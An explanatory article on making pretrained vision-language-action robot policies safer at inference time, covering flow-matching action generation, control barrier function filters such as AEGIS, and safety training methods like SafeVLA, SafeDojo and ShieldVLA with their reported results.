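# Making pretrained robot policies safer at inference time, without safety datasets or retraining

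## How pretrained robot policies produce actions, and where a safety layer acts

A robot policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Several groups now train general policies on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, and the resulting models can fold laundry or bag groceries when a user asks in ordinary language. But nothing guarantees that the arm won't knock something over during the task. To make a policy safer, an engineer can retrain it for safety, or leave it unchanged and add a layer that corrects its motions while the robot runs. Machine-learning researchers call running a trained model "inference", so they call the second approach "inference-time safety".

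*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) includes a simulated test in which a robot arm at a table is told to pick up a bowl while a wine bottle stands between the gripper and the bowl.

The policy that drives the arm is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained model that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot actions. Researchers build most VLAs by adding a motion output to a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a VLA of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The model combines an open vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with an "action expert" of another 300 million, which produces the movements. It receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles.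 In the bottle scene, an action is a short list of numbers: a velocity for the gripper, a rate of rotation, and a command to open or close. When a safety method is added to a VLA, the VLA is called the base policy, and the action it proposes before any correction is called the nominal action.

The base policy learned by imitation. Its training set pairs what the cameras recorded, and the instruction, with the action that a human operator or a planning program took at that moment. In their survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the policy as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$ over the action $a_t$, given the observations so far and the instruction $\ell$. The standard training objective, behaviour cloning, is then

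$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the demonstrated actions are as probable as possible in the situations where the demonstrators took them. Nothing else enters the formula.

From a single observation of the scene, many recent VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$. The length $H$ is 50 in π0, which is one second of motion at its top rate of 50 actions a second. English and colleagues use a version of its successor, π0.5, that outputs ten. The robot carries out actions from the chunk before the policy processes another image, and Li and colleagues describe this interval as a visual blind spot. If somebody moves the bottle during it, the base policy does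 not react until the next chunk. A safety layer can still use the chunk as a forecast of where the gripper is about to go.

### Two ways of producing an action

One family of VLAs generates actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. The designers divide the range of each action component, such as the gripper's sideways velocity, into bins and assign each bin a token. The network computes a score $z_i$ for every token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The policy picks a token from this distribution, then repeats the process for the next component with its earlier choices as part of the input. RT-2 and the open-source OpenVLA work this way. The delay grows with the number of components. The format is convenient for a safety layer because every bin has an explicit probability, and the layer can rule out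 the bins that lead toward the bottle before the policy picks.

π0 and many later models output continuous numbers, and they produce the whole chunk at once by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. A diffusion policy does this by applying a denoising network again and again to a candidate chunk. Flow matching is a close relative that usually needs fewer passes through the network, and its mathematics is short. Take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and an array of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them in a proportion set by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the flow time:

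$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)A + \tau\epsilon .$$

At $\tau = 1$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 0$ it is the demonstration. (Flow time is internal to the computation and has nothing to do with the time that passes while the arm moves.) As $\tau$ increases, the mixture travels along a straight line with constant velocity $\epsilon - A$. During training the network $v_\theta$ receives many such mixtures, together with the observation and instruction $o$, and learns to predict that velocity by minimising

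$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o) - (\epsilon - A) \big\|^2 .$$

To produce a new chunk, the policy draws fresh noise $A^1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards in $N$ equal steps of size $\delta = 1/N$:

$$A^{\tau-\delta} = A^\tau - \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o).$$

This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation, and each application is one denoising step. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (Zuo, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure in this form. π0 takes ten steps per chunk, and the far larger 552-billion-parameter model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four.

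Generating a chunk takes several steps because the network learns from many demonstrations. With only one demonstration, a perfectly trained network would need a single step, since subtracting $\epsilon - A$ from $\epsilon$ leaves $A$. With many, the same noisy chunk could have come from several of them, and a network that minimises squared error outputs the average of their velocities. If half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single step would produce the average of the two routes, which runs into the obstacle. With small steps, the chunk gradually comes to resemble one of the routes, the demonstrations of the other route drop out of the average, and the prediction settles. A safety method can also act between steps. At any $\tau$, $A^\tau - \tau\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o)$ estimates the finished chunk, and the estimate is rough at first but improves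 as $\tau$ falls.

The direction of flow time varies between papers. English and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues run it from 1 (noise) to 0 (action), and every formula here uses that convention, even where the source does not. Black and colleagues and *ScaleVLA* run it from 0 (noise) to 1 (action), so the velocity changes sign and the update adds the velocity term instead of subtracting it as above. (The π0 paper prints the velocity target as $\epsilon - A$ next to an update that requires $A - \epsilon$, apparently a slip.) The difference is only notational, but a correction for the stage $\tau = 0.2$ under one convention belongs at $\tau = 0.8$ under the other.

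### What successful demonstrations leave out

A policy may still drive the gripper into a bottle that is in plain view of its camera. The behaviour-cloning and flow-matching losses measure how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, averaged over the situations in the demonstrations, and neither contains a term for collisions. If no bottle ever stood in the way during the recordings, a policy that always takes the direct route to the bowl scores exactly as well as one that would go round a bottle. The vision-language part of the model may well recognise the bottle, because it was trained on many pictures of bottles, but in that case no demonstration linked a bottle in the path to a different arm motion.

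LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, has this gap. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *VLSA* that its objects rarely collide with the arm, so they built SafeLIBERO, the variant that the wine bottle comes from, to add obstacles. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that the field tends to collect and release only expert data with successful outcomes. They add that recording dangerous situations to fill the gap can endanger people and robots. Black and colleagues point out that careful demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a model trained only on them does not learn how to recover from one. They therefore trained their model first on a large body of more varied, lower-quality data.

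This argument concerns only obstacles absent from the demonstrations, so imitation may still teach avoidance when they are present. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, some with clutter or a person's hand in the way. A policy trained on these at least has detours to imitate, but someone has to produce the data first.

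### Safe states

A layer that is to keep the arm off the bottle needs a definition of safety that a computer can check. The usual device is a function $h$ of the state $x$, where the state lists the physical quantities that matter, such as the positions of gripper and bottle. The safe set contains every state in which the function is not negative:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

For the bottle, $h$ can be the distance between the gripper and the glass minus a margin, which English and colleagues set at one centimetre. This makes $h$ positive when the gripper is farther away than the margin and negative when it is closer. The same test works for a whole chunk. Each action contains a gripper velocity $v_k$, so adding up the velocities predicts the gripper's positions, $p_i = p_0 + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{i} v_k$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between actions. The chunk passes if $h$ is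 non-negative at every predicted position.

An arm may be inside the safe set but moving toward the bottle too fast to stop in time. Control barrier functions (CBFs) address this by limiting how quickly $h$ may fall. Safety also depends on what the state $x$ includes. If it covers only the gripper and the bottle, the elbow can knock a glass off the table while $h$ stays well above zero.

### Where a method can intervene

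A method can act at five points between the instruction and the arm's movement without changing the base policy's weights. The earliest is the instruction itself. The system can rewrite "Pick up the bowl" as "lift the gripper over the bottle, then pick up the bowl", or it can decline. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a language policy that revises the wording as the task proceeds and can refuse. This needs no access to the VLA's internals, but it works only as far as the VLA follows the new wording.

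A method can also act inside the network by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) multiplies them by a gate computed with a closed-form formula. It is meant to improve task behaviour in general, not safety in particular. Activations relate only indirectly to physical quantities such as the robot's clearance from an obstacle, so it is probably hard to state a safety guarantee for methods that act on them.

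Further along, the method can work during denoising. After each step English and colleagues predict the gripper's positions from the unfinished chunk, compute the smallest change $\Delta A^*$ that satisfies their safety condition, and add it:

$$A^{\tau-\delta} \leftarrow A^{\tau-\delta} + \Delta A^* .$$

The next denoising step starts from the corrected chunk, so the network can adjust the rest of the motion to fit the correction. In a policy that outputs tokens, the safety layer can act after the softmax computes the token probabilities and before the policy selects a token.

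Or the base policy can finish its work undisturbed. A safety filter then checks the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$ and replaces it when it would break a constraint. Hu and colleagues substitute the closest action that the constraint permits,

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraint},$$

and pass the nominal action through untouched when there is no danger. Their simulated arm runs at 20 actions a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for the check if it is to keep pace. A filter of this kind fits any policy that outputs the right sort of action, from tokens or from noise. In exchange, the base policy has no part in the correction and meets its consequences only at the next observation.

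The last place a safety layer can act is the speed of execution. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep the path that the policy generated and brake along it, so that the arm does not stray into positions unlike those in the training data. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to cars, keeping the planned steering and changing only the acceleration. When a person's hand crosses the table, slowing down may be enough. The wine bottle is harder to handle by braking, because it doesn't move out of the way and the arm stays stopped in front of it.

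### Frozen, training-free, and two kinds of hazard

A base policy is frozen if the safety method leaves its weights unchanged. The policy may already have been adapted after pretraining. Hu and colleagues and English and colleagues, for example, both start from a π0.5 adapted to LIBERO. A method is training-free if it needs no safety-labelled data and no safety training for either the base policy or any added component, so a method can keep the policy frozen without being training-free. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* is not training-free because it uses a trained component to write the instructions. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is not either, because it uses a learned checker. A trained component needs its own data and can fail in unfamiliar scenes for much the same reasons as the base policy.

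Authors use "training-free" more loosely than this, and the term can mislead even when it is correct. Hu and colleagues apply it to the kind of framework they set out to build. Their filter solves an optimisation problem and needs no training. To find the bottle, though, the method uses a vision-language model to name the most critical obstacle and a detector to locate it in the image. Both are general-purpose models trained by other people, so the method meets the definition, but it still depends on learned models. If the vision-language model names the wrong object, the filter keeps the arm away from that object instead of the bottle. English and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the obstacle positions from the simulator, which is not possible in a real kitchen.

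The bottle is a physical hazard because whether the arm hits it depends on shapes, positions and speeds. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of physical states. A semantic hazard also depends on what objects are and how people use them. Their examples include a blanket left on a space heater and peanuts served to someone with an allergy. Suppose the arm clears the bottle but sets the bowl, which is plastic, on a hot stove. An engineer could add material and temperature to the state and write another $h$, but only after thinking of the case, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list the long tail of such constraints.

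Cui and colleagues also reject a sharp boundary between physical and semantic safety, since a semantic hazard can have a physical outcome, such as a melted bowl. They place hazards along a spectrum. Toward the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context and the harm takes longer to appear. They still test the two separately, with four groups of tasks for physical safety and a fifth in which a model has to recognise unsafe instructions, from openly malicious requests to ones with a hidden trap.

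## What safety data and retraining cost

An engineer could also train the arm to go round the wine bottle. Papers that propose inference-time methods tend to begin by arguing against this. Hu and colleagues give four reasons: safe robot data are expensive and laborious to collect, retraining takes a prohibitive amount of computation, a method built into training is hard to apply to existing models, and training treats safety as a soft objective that the policy may give up to gain reward. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make much the same argument for their own filter in *Your Model Already Knows*. Neither paper gives a figure for the cost where it makes the claim.

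Any of the four could be true while the others are false. SafeVLA is the obvious method to check them against, because Hu and colleagues name it as an example of the kind of approach they want to avoid.

### How SafeVLA trains a policy

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes SPOC, a policy that already works, and trains it further with reinforcement learning. The policy tries actions, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. The robot has a mobile base and an arm, and its task is to find an object, pick one up, or do both in simulated houses. SPOC originally learned by imitation and chooses among 20 discrete actions, such as driving 20 centimetres or turning the gripper by 10 degrees.

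Besides the reward for finishing the task, the simulator charges a cost of 1 whenever the robot breaks a rule. There are five rules. The robot must not get stuck or keep colliding in a tight corner, hit something that its camera saw earlier but no longer sees, damage fragile things around its target, bring down a precariously placed object (a knife on the edge of a table, say), or touch dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The training problem is then a constrained Markov decision process, which asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected cost under a limit:

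$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le b_i .$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost for rule $i$, $b_i$ is its limit, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is 0.99, gives later costs slightly less weight. Ordinary gradient training cannot handle the side condition directly, so Zhang and colleagues turn it into a price. With a single total cost $J_c$, the problem becomes

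$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_r(\theta) + \lambda\,(J_c(\theta) - b)\big],$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. (The paper prints this formula without $b$, but its update rule includes it.) Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\theta_k) - b).$$

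The penalty for violations increases in the next round if the policy exceeds the limit and decreases if it stays below. With a lower penalty, training can again prioritize the task. The penalty starts at 0.001, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.035.

Zhang and colleagues set the limit $b$ to 20% of the cost at which FLaRe, a comparison policy, settled. FLaRe is the same SPOC model after reinforcement learning for task success alone. For finding an object, its cost settled at about 11.6, so the limit is about 2.3 per episode, and a policy that breaks a rule twice in every episode satisfies the constraint.

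The test houses were new to all the policies. Each cell gives the task success rate and then the average cost per episode:

| Task | Trained for the task only (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty for costs | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.36 | 75.0%, 4.76 | 86.5%, 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.08 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 92.8%, 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.36 | 45.0%, 18.19 | 63.7%, 8.08 |

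The paper's headline 83.58% reduction in cost refers to the sum of the three costs, which fell from 62.8 to 10.3, so the last row dominates it. The "+3.85%" for task success is a relative gain of about three percentage points. With around 200 test episodes per task, a difference of that size could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the safety training did not reduce task success. That is still a good result, since the fixed penalty in the middle column reduced the robot's successes on the hardest task by a quarter.

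### Who gets hurt while the robot learns

SafeVLA was trained entirely in a simulator, so the training endangered nobody. Zhang and colleagues used 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 three-dimensional objects. The simulator also supplied the safety labels. To find out which objects are precariously placed, for instance, it gives every object in the room a tiny push, checks whether it moves, and then puts everything back, which nobody could do in a real kitchen.

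The same training would be dangerous on a physical robot. On the object-finding task, SPOC's average safety cost started at 13.5 per episode and fell below the limit only after about a million training steps. An episode lasts at most 600 steps, so this phase took more than 1,600 episodes, and the robot broke safety rules throughout. The claim about danger therefore holds for reinforcement learning on hardware, but not for the method that the training-free papers cite.

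Simulation also takes work, mostly from the people who build the scenes. They have to think of the hazards and put them in before the policy can learn to avoid them. When Zhang and colleagues used the same training algorithm in plain one-room scenes without the planted hazards, the average safety cost for finding an object rose from 1.85 to 5.01, and task success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

The largest published figures for robot data are for ordinary task data, which a general policy needs whether or not anyone makes it safer, so they don't measure how much data safety training requires. According to Li and colleagues, the Open X-Embodiment collection contains about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) cites a paper on the model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 whose title gives over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. At 2,000 working hours a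 year, that is more than 50 years of recording.

Datasets made for safety are much smaller. *LIBERO-Safety* has just under 20,000 demonstrations. *SafeDojo* (2026), a later method from Peking University and several partners, uses 6,000 simulated episodes, 1,500 for each of the four task suites in SafeLIBERO, and half of those in each suite contain a collision. To move to a real arm, its developers added 50 collision-free demonstrations for each task and no unsafe ones. The policy practises inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action, while a small classifier estimates the probability of contact. The developers warn that prediction errors may build up over long sequences, which would make the estimates of both success and danger less reliable.

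### Why failures are missing from the datasets

The SafeDojo team could easily collect collisions because the untrained policy hits an obstacle in about a third of the benchmark's episodes. Collisions are rare in recordings from real robots, partly because behaviour cloning would teach the policy any collision left in the data, so it makes sense to discard those episodes. Human operators also avoid accidents, partly because a broken gripper ends the day's recording. Sinha and colleagues add that badly designed collection can reward people for volume rather than quality, and carefully recording a failure is slow.

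Near-accidents are probably even harder to find in the data. If the gripper passes two millimetres from the bottle but still puts the bowl on the plate, the episode goes into the dataset as a success. To learn from it, a safety method needs a record of when the danger arose, but Tayal and Nambi (2026) note in *ShieldVLA* that labels for individual moments are generally unavailable for camera data.

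Their own method reduces the labelling work because no one has to mark individual frames. A person or an automatic check records only whether anything unsafe happened in each episode. A general vision-language model then scores every frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A logistic regression with two parameters converts the weighted total of these scores into a safety margin. The method still needs some episodes in which something went wrong.

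Sinha and colleagues suggest other sources, such as web text and videos of people, which show many accidents without requiring a robot to cause them. But human hands differ from robot grippers, and web data raise privacy problems and contain population biases.

### The computing bill

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which is a lot of hardware for a university group but little for a company that trains robot models from scratch. Training took 15 million simulated steps each for finding an object and picking one up, and 25 million for the combined task. They do not state how many hours this took, so readers cannot calculate the price from their figures.

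"Prohibitive" looks too strong for this run, but the run is a poor guide to larger models. The trainable core of SPOC has three encoder and three decoder layers with a width of 512, whereas π0 has 3.3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning requires the policy to act millions of times, and each action takes more compute with a larger model. Hu and colleagues may be right about a model of that size, but their paper doesn't show it, and SafeVLA can't settle the question.

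How much extra work safety training adds also depends on what the team would have done otherwise. FLaRe, which was not trained for safety, trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA. A developer who already plans to improve a policy by reinforcement learning would therefore do most of that computation anyway, and the safety part adds only a cost signal and a second set of estimates. For a developer who would have used the pretrained policy as it was, all of the training is extra.

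Later work suggests that the policy training itself can be short. *SafeDojo* reports 20 to 100 policy updates, after 5,000 steps of adapting the video model. Each update requires imagined video, which takes a lot of computation to generate, so the number is not directly comparable with SafeVLA's. One training run is also rarely enough. On one SafeLIBERO task, the robot finished 38% of episodes without a collision when the initial penalty for contact was 0.1, 58% when it was 0.2 and 26% when it was 0.6. The developers had to train the policy several times to compare these penalties, and another robot or task may need another search.

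Retraining has the advantage of adding no computation when the robot runs. SafeVLA runs at the same speed after safety training as before, whereas a filter requires extra computation for every action.

### A limit on the average

The claim that training makes safety a preference is the best supported of the four, because it follows from the formulas. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 10 and $\lambda$ is currently 2. One route to the bowl brushes the bottle once, and a detour avoids it. If the detour lowers the chance of finishing by more than 20 percentage points, it loses more than 2 in expected reward, and training favours the route that touches the bottle. Training raises $\lambda$ only when the average cost is over the limit.

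The limit also applies to an average over episodes, so it does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Ignoring the discount, a policy that breaks no rule in 99 episodes and breaks one at 100 time steps in the hundredth has an average cost of 1. A policy that makes one harmless contact in every episode has the same average. The algorithm therefore treats the two as equally safe, although the second is safer for a person near the robot.

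Zhang and colleagues looked at the distribution of costs as well as the average. They report that SafeVLA eliminated trajectories with a cost above 10 and that its worst-case cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. This probably refers to the easier tasks, since it is hard to reconcile with an average cost of 8 on the combined task. They also created situations in which the robot could not succeed. FLaRe kept trying and had an average cost of 71.7, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA. The training therefore reduced severe cases in these tests, even though its objective doesn't require this.

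ShieldVLA changes the objective. Tayal and Nambi define a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative when the robot violates a constraint, much like the function $h$ of a safety filter, and they value a state by the worst moment that the best possible policy would still have to go through:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

A negative value means that the robot cannot avoid a violation. During training, ShieldVLA uses a learned estimate of this kind of value to choose what the policy learns from. When the estimate shows that the proposed action leaves a safe way to continue, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to become safer, so reward and cost no longer compete in the same situation. Across five test environments, ShieldVLA had on average 57% less cost than SafeVLA, and its task success rate was 13 percentage points higher.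 However, its estimate comes from finite data and a vision-language model's scores, and Tayal and Nambi report safety as a measured result and do not claim a guarantee.

A filter can refuse every action that breaks its constraint, at whatever loss of reward. *SafeDojo* includes a test of how this works out in practice. Its developers applied AEGIS, the filter of Hu and colleagues, and SafeVLA's training method to the same policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and ran them in SafeLIBERO scenes with an obstacle close to the target. The collision avoidance rates below are averages over the 16 tasks:

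| Method | Collision avoidance rate | Task success rate | Finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without further safety measures | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA training | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo training | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

The AEGIS filter prevented the most collisions, as one would expect from a hard constraint, but it often stopped the robot from finishing its tasks. On a real arm with 50 trials per method, SafeDojo finished 35 without touching the obstacle, SafeVLA 18 and AEGIS 8. These numbers come from a paper that proposes a competing method. Hu and colleagues, who tested AEGIS on π0.5, report that it raised task success by nearly 10%. The effect of a filter seems to depend a good deal on how well the base policy recovers after a correction. Nearly one AEGIS episode in five still contained a collision,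 so neither set of tests shows that the constraint always holds in practice.

### New models and new rules

SafeVLA's training procedure produces weights for one model. It also reduced unsafe behaviour in several other base policies, but Zhang and colleagues had to train each one separately. The procedure requires access to the model's weights and a simulator where the robot can practise, and a customer who controls a robot through a supplier's interface has neither. Further training may also weaken abilities the policy already had.

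It is less clear whether a new rule requires a new training run. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look through records of unsafe behaviour and propose five rules that had not been used in training, such as not colliding with walls and not getting stuck in doorways. The average cost under these rules was 11.14 for FLaRe and 0.53 for SafeVLA. However, they also report that the original rules already covered between 95% and 100% of the violations that the new ones flagged. For example, a robot that has learned not to collide in corners will collide less with walls. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how SafeVLA would handle a different sort of rule, such as keeping the plastic bowl off the stove.

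There is better evidence that safety training transfers to new surroundings, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each one. In a separate collection of 81 scene types, including hospitals, SafeVLA's average safety cost was 1.0 and FLaRe's was 10.5. The SafeDojo experiments also took policies trained with an obstacle beside the target and tested them on scenes with an obstacle farther along the path. SafeVLA finished 49.5% of those scenes without a collision, compared with 43.4% for the policy it started from.

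There is less evidence from real kitchens. Zhang and colleagues moved their pick-up policy to a two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they show this in videos and give no success rate. They also had to replace the noisy camera images with object positions from a separate model and tune the simulator to the robot's motion. They call the reliance on simulation a primary limitation.

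An inference-time layer also needs some preparation for each setting. Park and colleagues use the term "training-free" loosely for their filter, since they fine-tuned an image-segmentation model to find the movable objects in the scene. To adapt the filter to π0.5, they ran four episodes and picked out the part of the network that best indicates what the robot is reaching for, which is far less work than 15 million training steps. Changing a rule can be even easier, but only if the rule concerns something the layer can measure. For example, an engineer can change one number to keep the arm three centimetres from the bottle instead of one.

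## Filtering each action against known obstacles

The function $h$ includes the clearance an engineer chooses, such as one or three centimetres. A control barrier function also limits how quickly $h$ may fall, and the form of that limit determines when a filter intervenes.

### The barrier condition

Control engineers write the motion of a robot as

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u ,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $u$ is the command, $f(x)$ is the change that happens without any command, and $g(x)$ converts the command into motion. By the chain rule, $h$ changes at the rate

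$$\dot h = \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big).$$

For a gripper that takes velocity commands beside a stationary bottle, $f$ is zero, and $\dot h$ is the speed at which the gap widens or, if negative, closes. The filter permits a command only if

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the bottle $\alpha(h)$ is large, so the gap may close quickly. At the boundary of the safe set, where $h = 0$, it may not close at all. The function $h$ qualifies as a CBF if the robot has at least one command in every state that meets the condition.

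*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s. The theorem states that, in a system without a command, no trajectory can leave the safe set if and only if $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere on the boundary, provided the gradient of $h$ is not zero there. Some later methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ inside the safe set as well. Under that rule the gripper could back away from the bottle but never move closer, so it could hardly pick up a bowl next to it. The barrier condition keeps Nagumo's requirement at the boundary but allows $h$ to decrease inside the set.

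A short calculation shows why a robot that starts safe stays safe. Take $\alpha(h) = ah$ with a positive constant $a$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{at}h\big) = e^{at}\big(\dot h + ah\big) \ge 0,$$

so $e^{at}h$ never decreases, and therefore

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-at}.$$

If $h(0)$ is not negative, the right-hand side never becomes negative, so neither does $h$. If a knock or a modelling error has pushed the gripper over the boundary, $h(0)$ is negative and the right-hand side rises towards zero, so the condition forces the gripper back out. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical benefit because real robots sometimes cross the boundary.

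With this condition as the constraint, the search for the closest permitted action becomes

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^\top\big(f + g\,u\big) \ge -\alpha(h).$$

This is a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in $u$. Computers solve such problems very fast. With a single constraint and no limit on the size of the command, the answer is a formula, which Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give in a slightly more general form. First compute how much room the nominal action leaves,

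$$\eta = \nabla h^\top\big(f + g\,u_{\text{nom}}\big) + \alpha(h).$$

If $\eta \ge 0$, the nominal action passes unchanged. Otherwise

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{nom}} - \eta\,\frac{g^\top \nabla h}{\|g^\top \nabla h\|^2}.$$

This correction slows the gripper's motion towards the bottle just enough to meet the limit and leaves its sideways motion unchanged.

### Two centimetres from the bottle

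Hu and colleagues give enough constants to calculate when AEGIS intervenes. The gripper's velocity in metres per second is $\dot p = 0.2u$, where $u$ is the command, and the limit is $\alpha(h) = 10h$. The following numbers are calculated from these constants, not measured, and assume that a command of 1 is full speed.

When the gripper moves straight towards the bottle at full speed, the gap closes at 0.2 metres per second, so $\dot h = -0.2$. The barrier condition allows this as long as $0.2 \le 10h$, or $h \ge 0.02$, so the filter does nothing until the gap is down to 2 cm. At 1 cm it permits 0.1 metres per second, which is half of full speed, and at 0.5 cm it permits a quarter of full speed. If the gripper passes the bottle at an angle, only the part of its velocity that points at the bottle counts, so the filter starts to act at a smaller gap. At 60 degrees off the direct line, for example,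 it starts at 1 cm.

The arm receives 20 commands a second, so at full speed it moves 1 cm between commands. The first correction therefore comes about two commands before contact. English and colleagues criticise filters that check one action at a time for intervening this late. By then the base policy may have steered the gripper to where every path around the bottle needs a sharp turn.

An engineer could make the filter brake earlier by lowering the constant. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, it would begin to brake at 10 cm. But if the bowl is 4 cm from the bottle, the gripper still has to go there, and the filter would limit its approach to 8 cm a second at that distance. Raising the constant too far is unsafe because the robot holds each command for a twentieth of a second. In that time, a gripper closing in at the permitted speed covers a fraction $a/20$ of the remaining gap. With $a = 10$, the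 gap halves at each step. With any $a$ above 20, a single step could take the gripper through the boundary, even though the continuous-time proof still holds.

The filter can also bring the robot to a standstill, which engineers call deadlock. Suppose the bowl is directly behind the bottle and the policy keeps commanding a straight line to the bowl. The correction removes the part of the velocity that points at the bottle, which here is nearly all of it. The gripper creeps up to the boundary and stops there, so it stays safe but never finishes the task.

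Whether a slight offset to one side frees the gripper depends on the obstacle's shape. The examples here treat the gripper as a point and assume that the nominal command always aims at the goal. Beside a round obstacle, the sideways part of the command carries the gripper farther from the head-on position, and it slides around the obstacle. Along the flat side of a storage box, the sideways part pulls the gripper back to the spot nearest the goal, so it gets stuck from a range of starting positions. The gripper gets trapped if the obstacle's near side is flatter than a circle through that spot centred on the goal.

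*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that, for a closely related controller, such resting points can be stable even in a linear system with a single convex obstacle. The system then returns to the resting point after a small push. Chen and colleagues add that filtering can also produce endless loops, or paths that run off without bound, even when the unfiltered controller would reach its goal from any starting point. When the obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, so that a path on its left cannot be shifted gradually to its right without crossing it, the best a filter can achieve is a single unwanted resting point that is unstable.

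These results assume a controller that always steers to one fixed point, which a VLA does not do. The next camera image may lead the VLA to produce an action chunk that happens to go round the bottle. It may also lead to a worse chunk, because the filter has moved the gripper to a position the training data did not cover.

### From an image to a corrected action

The calculation above requires the bottle's position and shape. AEGIS gives a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, the task instruction and a picture of the table, and prompts it to describe exactly one obstacle by colour and type. A detector, GroundingDINO, uses this description to propose several boxes in the image, and AEGIS keeps the one with the highest confidence.

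AEGIS then uses the depth reading at each pixel in the box to convert that pixel into a 3D point. A second camera behind the scene does the same for the far side, since one camera sees only the front of the object. The combined points contain errors and bits of background, so AEGIS drops every point outside the workspace, then discards the 20% farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.

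It fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains all these points. The gripper also gets an ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 cm. An ellipsoid takes only a few numbers to describe, but the shortest distance between two of them has no simple formula. Hu and colleagues instead use a flat plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid at one point. If the obstacle's ellipsoid lies wholly on the other side of the plane, the two ellipsoids cannot overlap. They define $h$ as the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to the plane. This distance is never more than the true gap between the ellipsoids, and equals it when the plane touches at the best point. The program computes the point's motion and the gripper's command together, so the plane turns to face the obstacle as the arm goes past.

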